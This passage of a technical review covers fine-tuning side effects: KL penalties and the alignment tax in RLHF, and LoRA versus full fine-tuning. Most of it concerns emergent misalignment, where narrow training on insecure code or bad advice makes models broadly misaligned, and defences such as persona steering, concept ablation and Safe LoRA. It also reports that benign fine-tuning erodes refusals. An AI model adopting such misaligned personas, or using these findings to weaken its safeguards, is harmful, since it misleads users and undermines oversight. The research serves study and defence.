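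Ouyang and colleagues' default β was 0.02. In their reward model, a one-point gap between two answers' rewards means that people would prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. At the optimum, that gap would multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The model would almost always give the better answer, even if the reference model gave it once in a billion times. Training presumably stops well short of this optimum, so the length of the run matters as well as β.

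#### Why the guarantee fails for other prompts

If all answers to a prompt have the same reward c, the factor exp(c/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, and cancels. Then π* = π_ref for that prompt. With unlimited capacity, RLHF would therefore change the answers to a question about soup only if the reward model scored some of them higher than others.

This no longer holds when prompts share weights. Suppose a model answers both a maths question and a soup question with yes or no, and a single weight θ sets the log-odds of yes for both. Initially θ = 0, so the model says yes to each question 50% of the time. Saying yes to the maths question earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. If we train only on the maths question, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, the best θ is 1/β = 2. The model now says yes to both questions 88% of the time, although nothing rewarded it for changing its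 answer about soup.

Including the soup question doubles the penalty for moving θ, so the best value of θ falls to 1 and both probabilities fall to 73%. This reduces both the side effect and the intended change. A model with a separate weight for each question could have kept the soup question at 50% and still reached 88% on the other.

*RL Forgets!* (2026) makes the same distinction for models trained on one task after another. The KL divergence on earlier tasks' prompts limits how much performance on those tasks can fall, but the usual penalty covers only the current task. For any score between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over whole answers. A divergence of 0.02 on an earlier task's prompts therefore limits the loss on that task to 10 percentage points.

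Reported values are rarely small enough for this bound to help, even on the right prompts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a final divergence of 0.082 per token, measured on only one task, and describes it as mild. Over a 50-token answer, that adds up to about 4, which makes the bound greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps with its original purpose. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans and called its score the *gold* reward. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and PPO trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model against these imperfect copies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

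R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. It rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls as the model learns to exploit the copy's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

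At a given KL divergence, models trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the imperfect reward model but no higher on gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT best when the KL penalty coefficient, β, was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a run of fixed length with no penalty can continue past the peak of their reward curve. However, Gao and colleagues measured reward only on the kind of instructions used in training, so their curve doesn't show what happened to other abilities.

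### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues did measure other abilities, and found that RLHF had made several of them worse. They called this loss an *alignment tax*. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
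| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT caused about five of the 13 points lost on translation, and PPO caused the rest despite the penalty. On DROP, PPO caused the whole loss.

The last column shows results for a version of PPO that also trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues added γ times the average log-probability of that text to the objective, which recovered most or all of the losses in the table. This hardly changed the contractors' preferences between answers, so the two versions of PPO can be compared at roughly equal target success.

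Raising the KL penalty didn't work as well as mixing in pretraining text. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues increased β to 2, a hundred times the default, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The pretraining text probably worked better because it covered far more of what GPT-3 could do than the customers' requests to which the penalty was applied. However, the amount of pretraining text they settled on doubled the training time.

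The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) is more positive about the KL penalty. It reports that, with Alibaba's particular reward model, a coefficient of 0.04 was enough to prevent losses in common sense and reading comprehension, though not in code or maths. Alibaba also mixed in pretraining text.

### Penalties, LoRA and averaging on the same task

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a wider range of remedies. (Yong Lin, the lead author, is not the Lin of the 2026 study of SFT.) They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, and tested it on common sense, reading comprehension and translation. They mainly used rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the best answer to each prompt.

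They tried these remedies at several strengths:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalties on the absolute or squared change in the weights
- LoRA at ranks from 16 to 512
- distillation, which penalizes the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs
- averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

All of them reduced both the tax and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others. Similar averaging had also helped in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Xia.

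LoRA might have done better with different settings. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for rejection sampling and chose 0.00001, but they list the same rate for LoRA, for which it was probably too low. When they applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers alone, only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. When they included the attention layers, rank 16 did well. The choice of which matrices LoRA changed therefore mattered at least as much as its rank.

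In a separate comparison under PPO, Lin and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but model averaging gave a much better trade-off between forgetting and reward. They couldn't go below 0.05 because the fully fine-tuned model then collapsed before reaching its best reward, suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. The penalty therefore helped keep training stable.

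Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Ouyang and colleagues used two reading tests to choose their mixing strength, so their results may also make mixing look more generally effective than it is. Lin and colleagues used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but this was still only a tiny fraction of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.

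Averaging can improve both sides of the trade-off. Lin and colleagues used separate averaging ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose by only 0.2 points and the reading score by 1.3.

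### Can low rank replace the KL term?

Sun and colleagues ran PPO on LLaMA 7B with rank-8 LoRA in the attention layers, with and without a KL penalty. Other language models judged its answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. As a test of side effects, Sun and colleagues asked for 183 short biographies and measured the share of stated facts that were correct:

| Model | Win rate | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
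|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

(The Jensen–Shannon penalty averages the two models' KL divergences from the midpoint between them.)

Removing the KL penalty from LoRA did not lower the win rate, and it lowered factual accuracy by one point. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA without a penalty won slightly more often and was about four points more accurate. Its biographies contained nearly as many facts, so longer answers from full fine-tuning don't explain much of the difference in accuracy.

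Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already keeps the model close to the original by freezing most of its weights, but their measurements count against a simple version of this explanation. By step 180, the KL divergence on the evaluation prompts was about six times as large without the penalty as with it. The outputs moved far from the original model's, but the win rate and factual accuracy held up. Win rates were best at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and fell at much higher divergences, so LoRA didn't remove the need to stop training in time.

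The comparison with full fine-tuning is also loose. Sun and colleagues trained their LoRA models for 100 steps, but they downloaded the fully fine-tuned model from the AlpacaFarm project, which had trained it for the equivalent of 40 of those steps. They lacked the hardware for the most informative run, full fine-tuning without the KL penalty. If that model had also kept its factual accuracy, the result would provide little evidence about the effect of low rank. Lin and colleagues observed that LoRA could sometimes reach a higher reward under PPO because the fully fine-tuned model collapsed first.

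### Reasoning training without the penalty

Much recent reinforcement learning rewards models for correct answers to maths and similar problems instead of for answers people prefer. A reliable answer checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens the original case for a KL penalty. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes the standard form of GRPO as having both clipping and a KL penalty, but some developers drop the penalty.

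Removing the KL penalty makes little difference to performance on the target task in some experiments. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on five reasoning tests after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% without it, though these tests are unlikely to reveal damage to other abilities. *APO* (2025) tracked a vision-language model over a longer training run. Without the penalty, the model scored higher at most steps on maths questions with pictures, but its score later declined while the penalised model's kept rising. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting, although the score that fell measured reasoning, which the training was meant to improve.

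*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) tested retention more directly by training on several tasks in sequence. Removing the KL penalty didn't lower the final average accuracy, but training became unstable towards the end of the sequence. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments with PPO, the penalty seems to have helped stability more than retention.

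*RL Forgets!* found severe forgetting under a range of reinforcement learning methods on a benchmark of newer, less familiar tasks. Earlier task sequences may have been too easy, since a model needs to change less to learn a task it already does fairly well. Training on a single domain can also cause forgetting. In *CapTrack* (2026), GRPO on legal questions lowered the abilities of three models by about 4% on average, with larger losses in following instructions and keeping to a format. Huang and colleagues' GRPO-style comparison on maths found no such loss for Qwen, so the domain or the reward may matter as much as the penalty.

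Comparisons of GRPO with and without the KL penalty also depend on the penalty's strength. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested coefficients of 0.001, which is a documented default, and 0.1. The smaller one left accuracy intact but made the model's solutions no more legible to the original model. The larger one kept the solutions closer to what the original model would write but lowered accuracy by more than five points compared with plain GRPO. Removing a penalty of 0.001 may therefore change little because the penalty was too weak to have much effect.

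A KL penalty can also be limited to the behaviour worth keeping. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it only to correct answers, so the model can still unlearn its old mistakes. Removing the part of the loss that preserves existing abilities caused pronounced forgetting in maths on Qwen3-1.7B. Estimating the penalty from 32 samples instead of 8 could improve retention with little effect on learning the new task, but the model has to generate more answers at every step.

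## Does narrow harmful training spread further under LoRA or under full fine-tuning?

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that nobody mentioned. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. In the main experiment, 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect that the gap comes from how the eight questions were selected.

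In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips on extreme sports. A rank-one LoRA in a few layers was enough to misalign a model with half a billion parameters, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). Full fine-tuning also misaligned models of up to 14 billion parameters. Harmful training can therefore spread at the lowest possible rank and with no limit on rank, but these results don't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning spreads it further.

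### The same insecure code under both methods

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. They used Betley and colleagues' code, one prompt format and one pass through the data, with LoRA at rank 32 on every linear layer. They sampled 800 answers from each model to the eight questions and measured the share that were both coherent and misaligned.

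The rate was 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. On the base version of the model, which had no instruction training, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. With LoRA, the rate was also 3.3 percentage points higher after training on insecure code than on secure code (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3), while full fine-tuning showed no clear difference between the two datasets. The difference between the methods held across four repeated runs.

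A poor learning rate for full fine-tuning is unlikely to explain this. Drake and Eberstadt tried three rates and one to three epochs, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. They ran no such sweep for LoRA, which they trained at a low rate of 0.00001. But Kaczér and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA on the same model and code at ten times that rate, and measured a similar 4.2%.

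Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell as the rank rose:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, among all answers | Misaligned, among coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

These models sometimes answer an ordinary question with code, which can't show much of a persona, so the prose column excludes those answers. Excluding them reduces the drop from eightfold to fivefold.

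#### Unequal learning

The rank-64 model wrote insecure code about four times as often as the rank-1 model (last column). This complicates the comparison because the models didn't learn the target behaviour equally well. The method that learned less usually looks better on side effects, but here the rank-1 model learned less of the narrow behaviour and still showed more harmful behaviour outside it.

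Two pairs of models happened to write insecure code at nearly the same rate. The rank-1 and rank-32 models both did so 1.4% of the time, but the rank-1 model gave misaligned answers twice as often. Drake and Eberstadt also tested the fully fine-tuned model during training. At step 11, it wrote insecure code in 3.1% of answers and gave misaligned answers 0.75% of the time. The rank-8 model wrote insecure code at almost the same rate, 3.2%, but 7.4% of its answers were misaligned. If the two insecure-code rates are comparable, this second pair is the best evidence that LoRA spread the harm further than full fine-tuning when both had learned the target behavior equally well.

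The trend across ranks is weaker evidence because it comes from one run per rank. The rank-32 model in the table has a rate of 5.1%, while the main experiment gave 3.4% at the same rank. Drake and Eberstadt also used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies the update by α/√r instead of α/r. If α was 64 at every rank, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, which could explain part of the trend.

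The trend also doesn't appear in smaller models. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Outside the Qwen family, Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B, which wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control (21% against 10%). It gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, against 0.5% for the control.

#### Bad medical advice

Narrow harmful training can spread under full fine-tuning. Training the 32B model on bad medical advice made 22% of its answers misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The rate for the 7B model was about 24% after training on bad advice.

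Drake and Eberstadt didn't run LoRA on the medical data, but Kaczér and colleagues ran rank-32 LoRA on another set of bad medical advice and found rates of 20% at 7B and 35% at 32B. The datasets, judges and prompt formats all differ, so these figures show at most that the tenfold gap seen with code has no obvious counterpart in medicine.

### Does a small update reuse an existing persona?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the gap to capacity. They think the model already contains something like a harmful character before fine-tuning, and that strengthening this character makes insecure code more likely. A low-rank update has little room to build a separate solution for the coding task, so training strengthens the existing character, which then affects answers to everything else. Full fine-tuning has room for a dedicated solution and can leave the character unchanged.

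To look for this character, they took the model's average internal activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. The result is the *persona direction*. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the change in activations caused by fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. The cosine was 0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

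The persona direction also appears to affect behaviour. Adding one model's persona direction to a related model's activations made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

The capacity part of the account is based on how the training loss changes when the activations are pushed along the persona direction. Before fine-tuning, this push lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the persona no longer helped with the task. But the slope on *secure* code was already −0.37 before training, so much of the apparent shortcut has nothing to do with the flaws in the code.

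The negative cosine under full fine-tuning also isn't specific to insecure code. Across repeated runs it averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, so it can't come from a dedicated solution for writing insecure code. It also isn't obvious that LoRA lacks capacity here. At rank 1, adapters on every linear layer of this model have about 8 million trainable parameters, and the dataset has 6,000 short programs.

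#### Is it the size of the update?

Another possible explanation is that full fine-tuning spreads less because its update is larger. A large update might build the narrow solution, while a small one relies on the persona. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty on the squared change in the weights to full fine-tuning. As the penalty's strength rose from 0 to 0.01, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the penalty had an effect. The misalignment rates at the four strengths were 0.12%, 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12%. Shrinking the update did not produce anything like LoRA's spread, and they conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its norm.

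The unpenalized model had almost no misalignment to begin with, so the test can't show whether limiting the update's size would reduce the spread of misalignment where it does occur. Training a norm-bounded LoRA would test that. The rise from one misaligned answer in 800 to nine is also hard to interpret, because coherence rose from 59% to 99% over the same range, which meant more answers could count as misaligned.

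Keeping updates small could make harmful training spread further. Kaczér and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model needed a smaller weight change to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain. If that is right, tightly capping the update's norm might favour general misalignment.

#### Why medicine spreads and code doesn't

Drake and Eberstadt explain the medical result by adding a second variable, the distance between what a dataset teaches and general misalignment. In their account, bad medical advice is close to general misalignment, so fitting it misaligns the model at any rank. Insecure code is far from it, so only a low-capacity update fits the code by making the model generally misaligned.

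This distance doesn't simply reflect how harmful the data look. Insecure code scored 38 on a 0–100 scale of explicit harm and led to a misalignment rate of 0.1% after full fine-tuning. Medical advice scored 48 and led to 21.7%, financial advice 53 and 13.9%, and extreme sports 66 and 6.4%. The slope of the training loss along the persona direction at the end of full fine-tuning correctly ranked the four datasets by misalignment rate, but a random ordering would do so one time in 24.

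Drake and Eberstadt cite work at OpenAI in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, which is awkward for their account. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure that distance, and their geometric measure is weak even in Qwen. Their account is difficult to refute if they can assume a different distance for each new model, and for now it is a plausible explanation of results from one 32B model.

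### What a KL penalty costs

Kaczér and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA in all their main experiments, so the results can't be used to compare parameterizations. They do show the effect of adding an output penalty while the parameterization stays the same. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then measured misalignment on general questions and on held-out questions from the training domain. A good defence should leave the narrow behaviour in place, because a customer may want it for legitimate reasons.

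They compared these defences:

- a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, calculated on the training examples, with the original model as the reference
- a feature-distance penalty (LDIFS), which charges for the squared change in internal activations at every fifth layer
- persona steering, which *adds* an "evil" direction to the activations during training and takes it away afterwards
- inoculation, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
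- interleaving, which mixes in harmless examples equal to 5% of the harmful data

In a refined version of interleaving, they chose harmless answers that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did, and dropped refusals. The results for the 7B model on two of the datasets were:

| Defence | Code: general misalignment | Code: narrow behaviour | Medical: general misalignment | Medical: narrow behaviour |
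|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Feature distance | 3.6% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Persona steering | 0.1% | 51.3% | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation | 1.9% | 53.2% | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Interleaving, random | 0.6% | 51.7% | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Interleaving, selected | 0.3% | 52.8% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment on both datasets, but it also removed half of the narrow behaviour on code and almost a third on medicine. Because the penalty applied only to the training prompts, it could reduce the spread only by limiting how much the model changed on those prompts.

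A weaker penalty worked much better on code. With a coefficient of 0.03, it reduced general misalignment by 87% and kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour. On medical advice, the same coefficient only halved general misalignment. None of the five strengths tested on the three advice datasets removed 90% of the general misalignment while keeping 90% of the narrow behaviour.

The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. In one task, the model had to do arithmetic with the meanings of plus and times swapped. Its accuracy reached 30% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at zero with the penalty. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Perhaps the penalty interfered less with the Faroese task because the answers are phrases copied from a passage, whereas swapped arithmetic requires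 answers to which the original model assigns very low probability.

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1. It also left narrow behaviour and coherence unchanged, so the coefficients were probably too small to constrain the model. This result isn't much evidence against penalizing activations in general.

Persona steering had the lowest general misalignment on both datasets in the table. It reduced the narrow behaviour slightly on code and a lot on medicine, where the narrow rate at 32B fell from 64% to 3%. It was also the worst choice for reinforcement learning, where a 3B model scored 91% on school maths problems without steering and 66% or 38% with it, depending on its strength.

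Selected interleaving gave the best balance at 7B. At 32B, adding 5% harmless data left 7.9% general misalignment after medical training, compared with 35.4% without a defence. Adding 50% reduced it to 0.4% and kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour. The harmless data could provide a training signal on prompts outside the harmful domain, which the KL penalty lacked.

Interleaving may work less well than standard questions suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting harmful data with benign data can leave a model that behaves well until some feature of the context triggers misaligned behaviour. The same was true of inoculation and of later training on harmless conversations. Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a little further training without the KL penalty lets the misalignment spread after all.

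The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as a lower learning rate or an earlier stop. Either might have reduced the spread at the same level of narrow behaviour, as lower rates reduced forgetting in capability fine-tuning. These runs all used a learning rate of 0.0001 and tested each setting once.

### Removing directions during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's activations while it trains. For a direction p of length 1 and an activation h, the program replaces h with

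h − (h·p)p

on every pass. People find the directions beforehand with interpretability tools and choose the ones that look related to the unwanted behaviour. The program stops removing them once training ends. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that removed only their persona direction. With it removed, 2.0% of coherent prose responses were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The rates of insecure code, the target behavior, were fairly similar, at 8.0% and 10.4%. Removing the persona direction therefore reduced the spread without greatly changing target success, although they did only one run of each.

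In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed several directions at once from Qwen2.5-14B during training. He had extracted them before any harmful training by comparing how the model represents the same text when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless or as careful. Removing them lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show a reduction in misalignment at the same level of narrow learning.

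He also applied the same projection to the gradient of the weights instead of the activations. Misalignment was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it, which is evidence against projected updates as a defence, at least in this form. One possible reason is that a layer that can't write along the persona direction can still change its output in other ways, which later layers can turn into the same persona.

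#### When pushing away makes it worse

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. They fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while subtracting this direction from its activations. After they stopped subtracting it, 49.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%. The increase appeared in all three repeated runs.

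Suppose, for example, that fitting the medical data requires a persona activation of 1. If the program subtracts 1 throughout training, the weights have to learn to produce 2, and the activation rises to 2 once the subtraction stops. If the program adds 1 instead, as in persona steering, the weights don't need to produce any of the activation.

Drake and Eberstadt take their result as a warning that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. However, subtracting a fixed amount along that direction is different from removing it, because the weights can compensate by producing more. Projection removes the direction by setting the activation along it to zero, whatever the weights do. Drake and Eberstadt used projection only on code and subtraction only on medical data, so the medical data may not have caused the failure.

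Projection can also increase misalignment if the direction comes from the wrong model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Mingxuan Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), training Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice made 4.5% of its answers misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction after training lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

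Blocking may also only delay the spread. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in a fixed set of internal features during training. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned with longer training even though the penalty was still in place.

### How robust is the effect?

A difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is worth explaining only if the misalignment is reliable, and training on insecure code often doesn't produce it reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models with rank-32 LoRA and tested them on 240 prompts. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, were worse in only one run.

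Nadaf couldn't reproduce the original contrast on Qwen2.5-14B either. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose, which should have been harmless. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, LoRA produced about three percentage points more misalignment than full fine-tuning. That gap is no bigger than these differences, although their repeated runs and secure-code controls make it harder to dismiss.

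Bad advice misaligns models more dependably, and rank seems to matter less with it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used risky financial advice to misalign Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA at ranks 1 and 32. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model almost permanently, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found no link between misaligned behaviour and a sudden turn in the LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues had reported.

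The format of the data can matter as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the meaning the same, and misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. They explain this by the distance between the training data and the test question in the original model's activations. Answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and data. Models that were only prompted to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that training switches on a general evil persona.

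Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result with LoRA in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained models on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

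These findings suggest a second possible explanation for the contrast between code and medicine under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to distance from the persona, but their medical data also resemble the test questions much more than their code does. Full fine-tuning on insecure code rewritten as advice would separate the two explanations, and running LoRA on the same data would show whether the gap between the methods persists when the format changes.

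The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps and found that misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. In the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant misalignment effect had, on average, 93% of the final task performance. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints aren't accessible, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the performance.

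Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, seem to disagree. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better general alignment without a higher training loss. But a model can reach nearly its final skill at a task while its training loss is still falling, so both results can be right. Training for a fixed number of steps may therefore stop one method before misalignment appears and another after. Drake and Eberstadt rule this out for full fine-tuning on code, where misalignment stayed below 1% at every checkpoint, but they didn't publish a similar curve for LoRA at each rank.

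## Do low-rank updates protect refusals and reasoning ability?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer who later fine-tunes such a model on harmless data can weaken those refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca. Refusals weakened less than after training on harmful examples, but unlike emergent misalignment, the effect required no harmful data.

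Their main Llama-2 experiments used full fine-tuning, but low-rank updates don't prevent the problem. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with rank-8 LoRA. The share of answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. GPT-4's average harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of those answers must have been fairly harmless. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a suitable learning rate, the share without a refusal phrase rose by only about three percentage points. A higher learning rate weakened refusals further but also made the model much less useful.

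### Correcting the update after training

Safe LoRA edits a finished LoRA update in three steps:

1. For each adapted matrix, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_chat − W_base. The method treats V as the alignment direction, although V also contains everything else that chat training taught.
2. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by a matrix C built from V.
3. Replace ΔW with CΔW wherever the cosine between the two is below a threshold.

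An exact projection would use C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but if V is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm. This formula multiplies the update's component along V's i-th left singular vector by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value, so it rescales the update and isn't a true projection.

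Suppose V is 4096 by 4096, with one singular value of 1 and the rest equal to 0.1. Its Frobenius norm is then about 6.5, so C nearly deletes the update, keeping 15% of it along the strongest direction and 0.15% along every other.

In one of the paper's experiments, Hsu and colleagues trained a model on 100 harmful examples and then applied C to every adapted layer. The harmfulness rating returned to 1.055, against 1.058 for the original model, and the score for general answer quality returned to 6.34, against 6.31. Applying C seems to have had much the same effect as deleting the update, so a useful control would be to remove the update from the same layers and compare the scores.

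The experiment on harmless dialogue summaries is more informative because the model had something to learn. LoRA raised Llama-2's summary score from 34% to 49.6%, but it also raised the share of answers without a refusal from 3.0% to 9.7%. Applying C to about 11% of the layers reduced that share to 3.9%, with a summary score of 51.0%. Llama-2 could evidently write summaries without those layers' full updates. On Llama-3, the correction barely changed the share of answers without a refusal (7.3% to 7.0%) and lowered the summary score by 1.4 points.

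*CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler correction, which keeps the part of the update that agrees with V and gradually shrinks the rest.

### Constraining the update during training

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict the update from the start. (The lead author is Mingjie Li, not the Li of the six-method comparison or of the work on emergent misalignment.) Their update is

ΔW = C(BA − B₀A₀), with C = I − UUᵀ.

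The 32 columns of U are the strongest directions in a layer's output when the model reads harmful requests followed by refusals. About 300 such pairs are enough to calculate them. The update can still change the layer's output on a harmful request, but not along those directions. OPLoRA's left-hand projection works the same way, except that it takes its directions from the weights alone.

Li and colleagues trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch, then measured the share of harmful answers to held-out requests. At rank 32 the results were:

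| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 31.7% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
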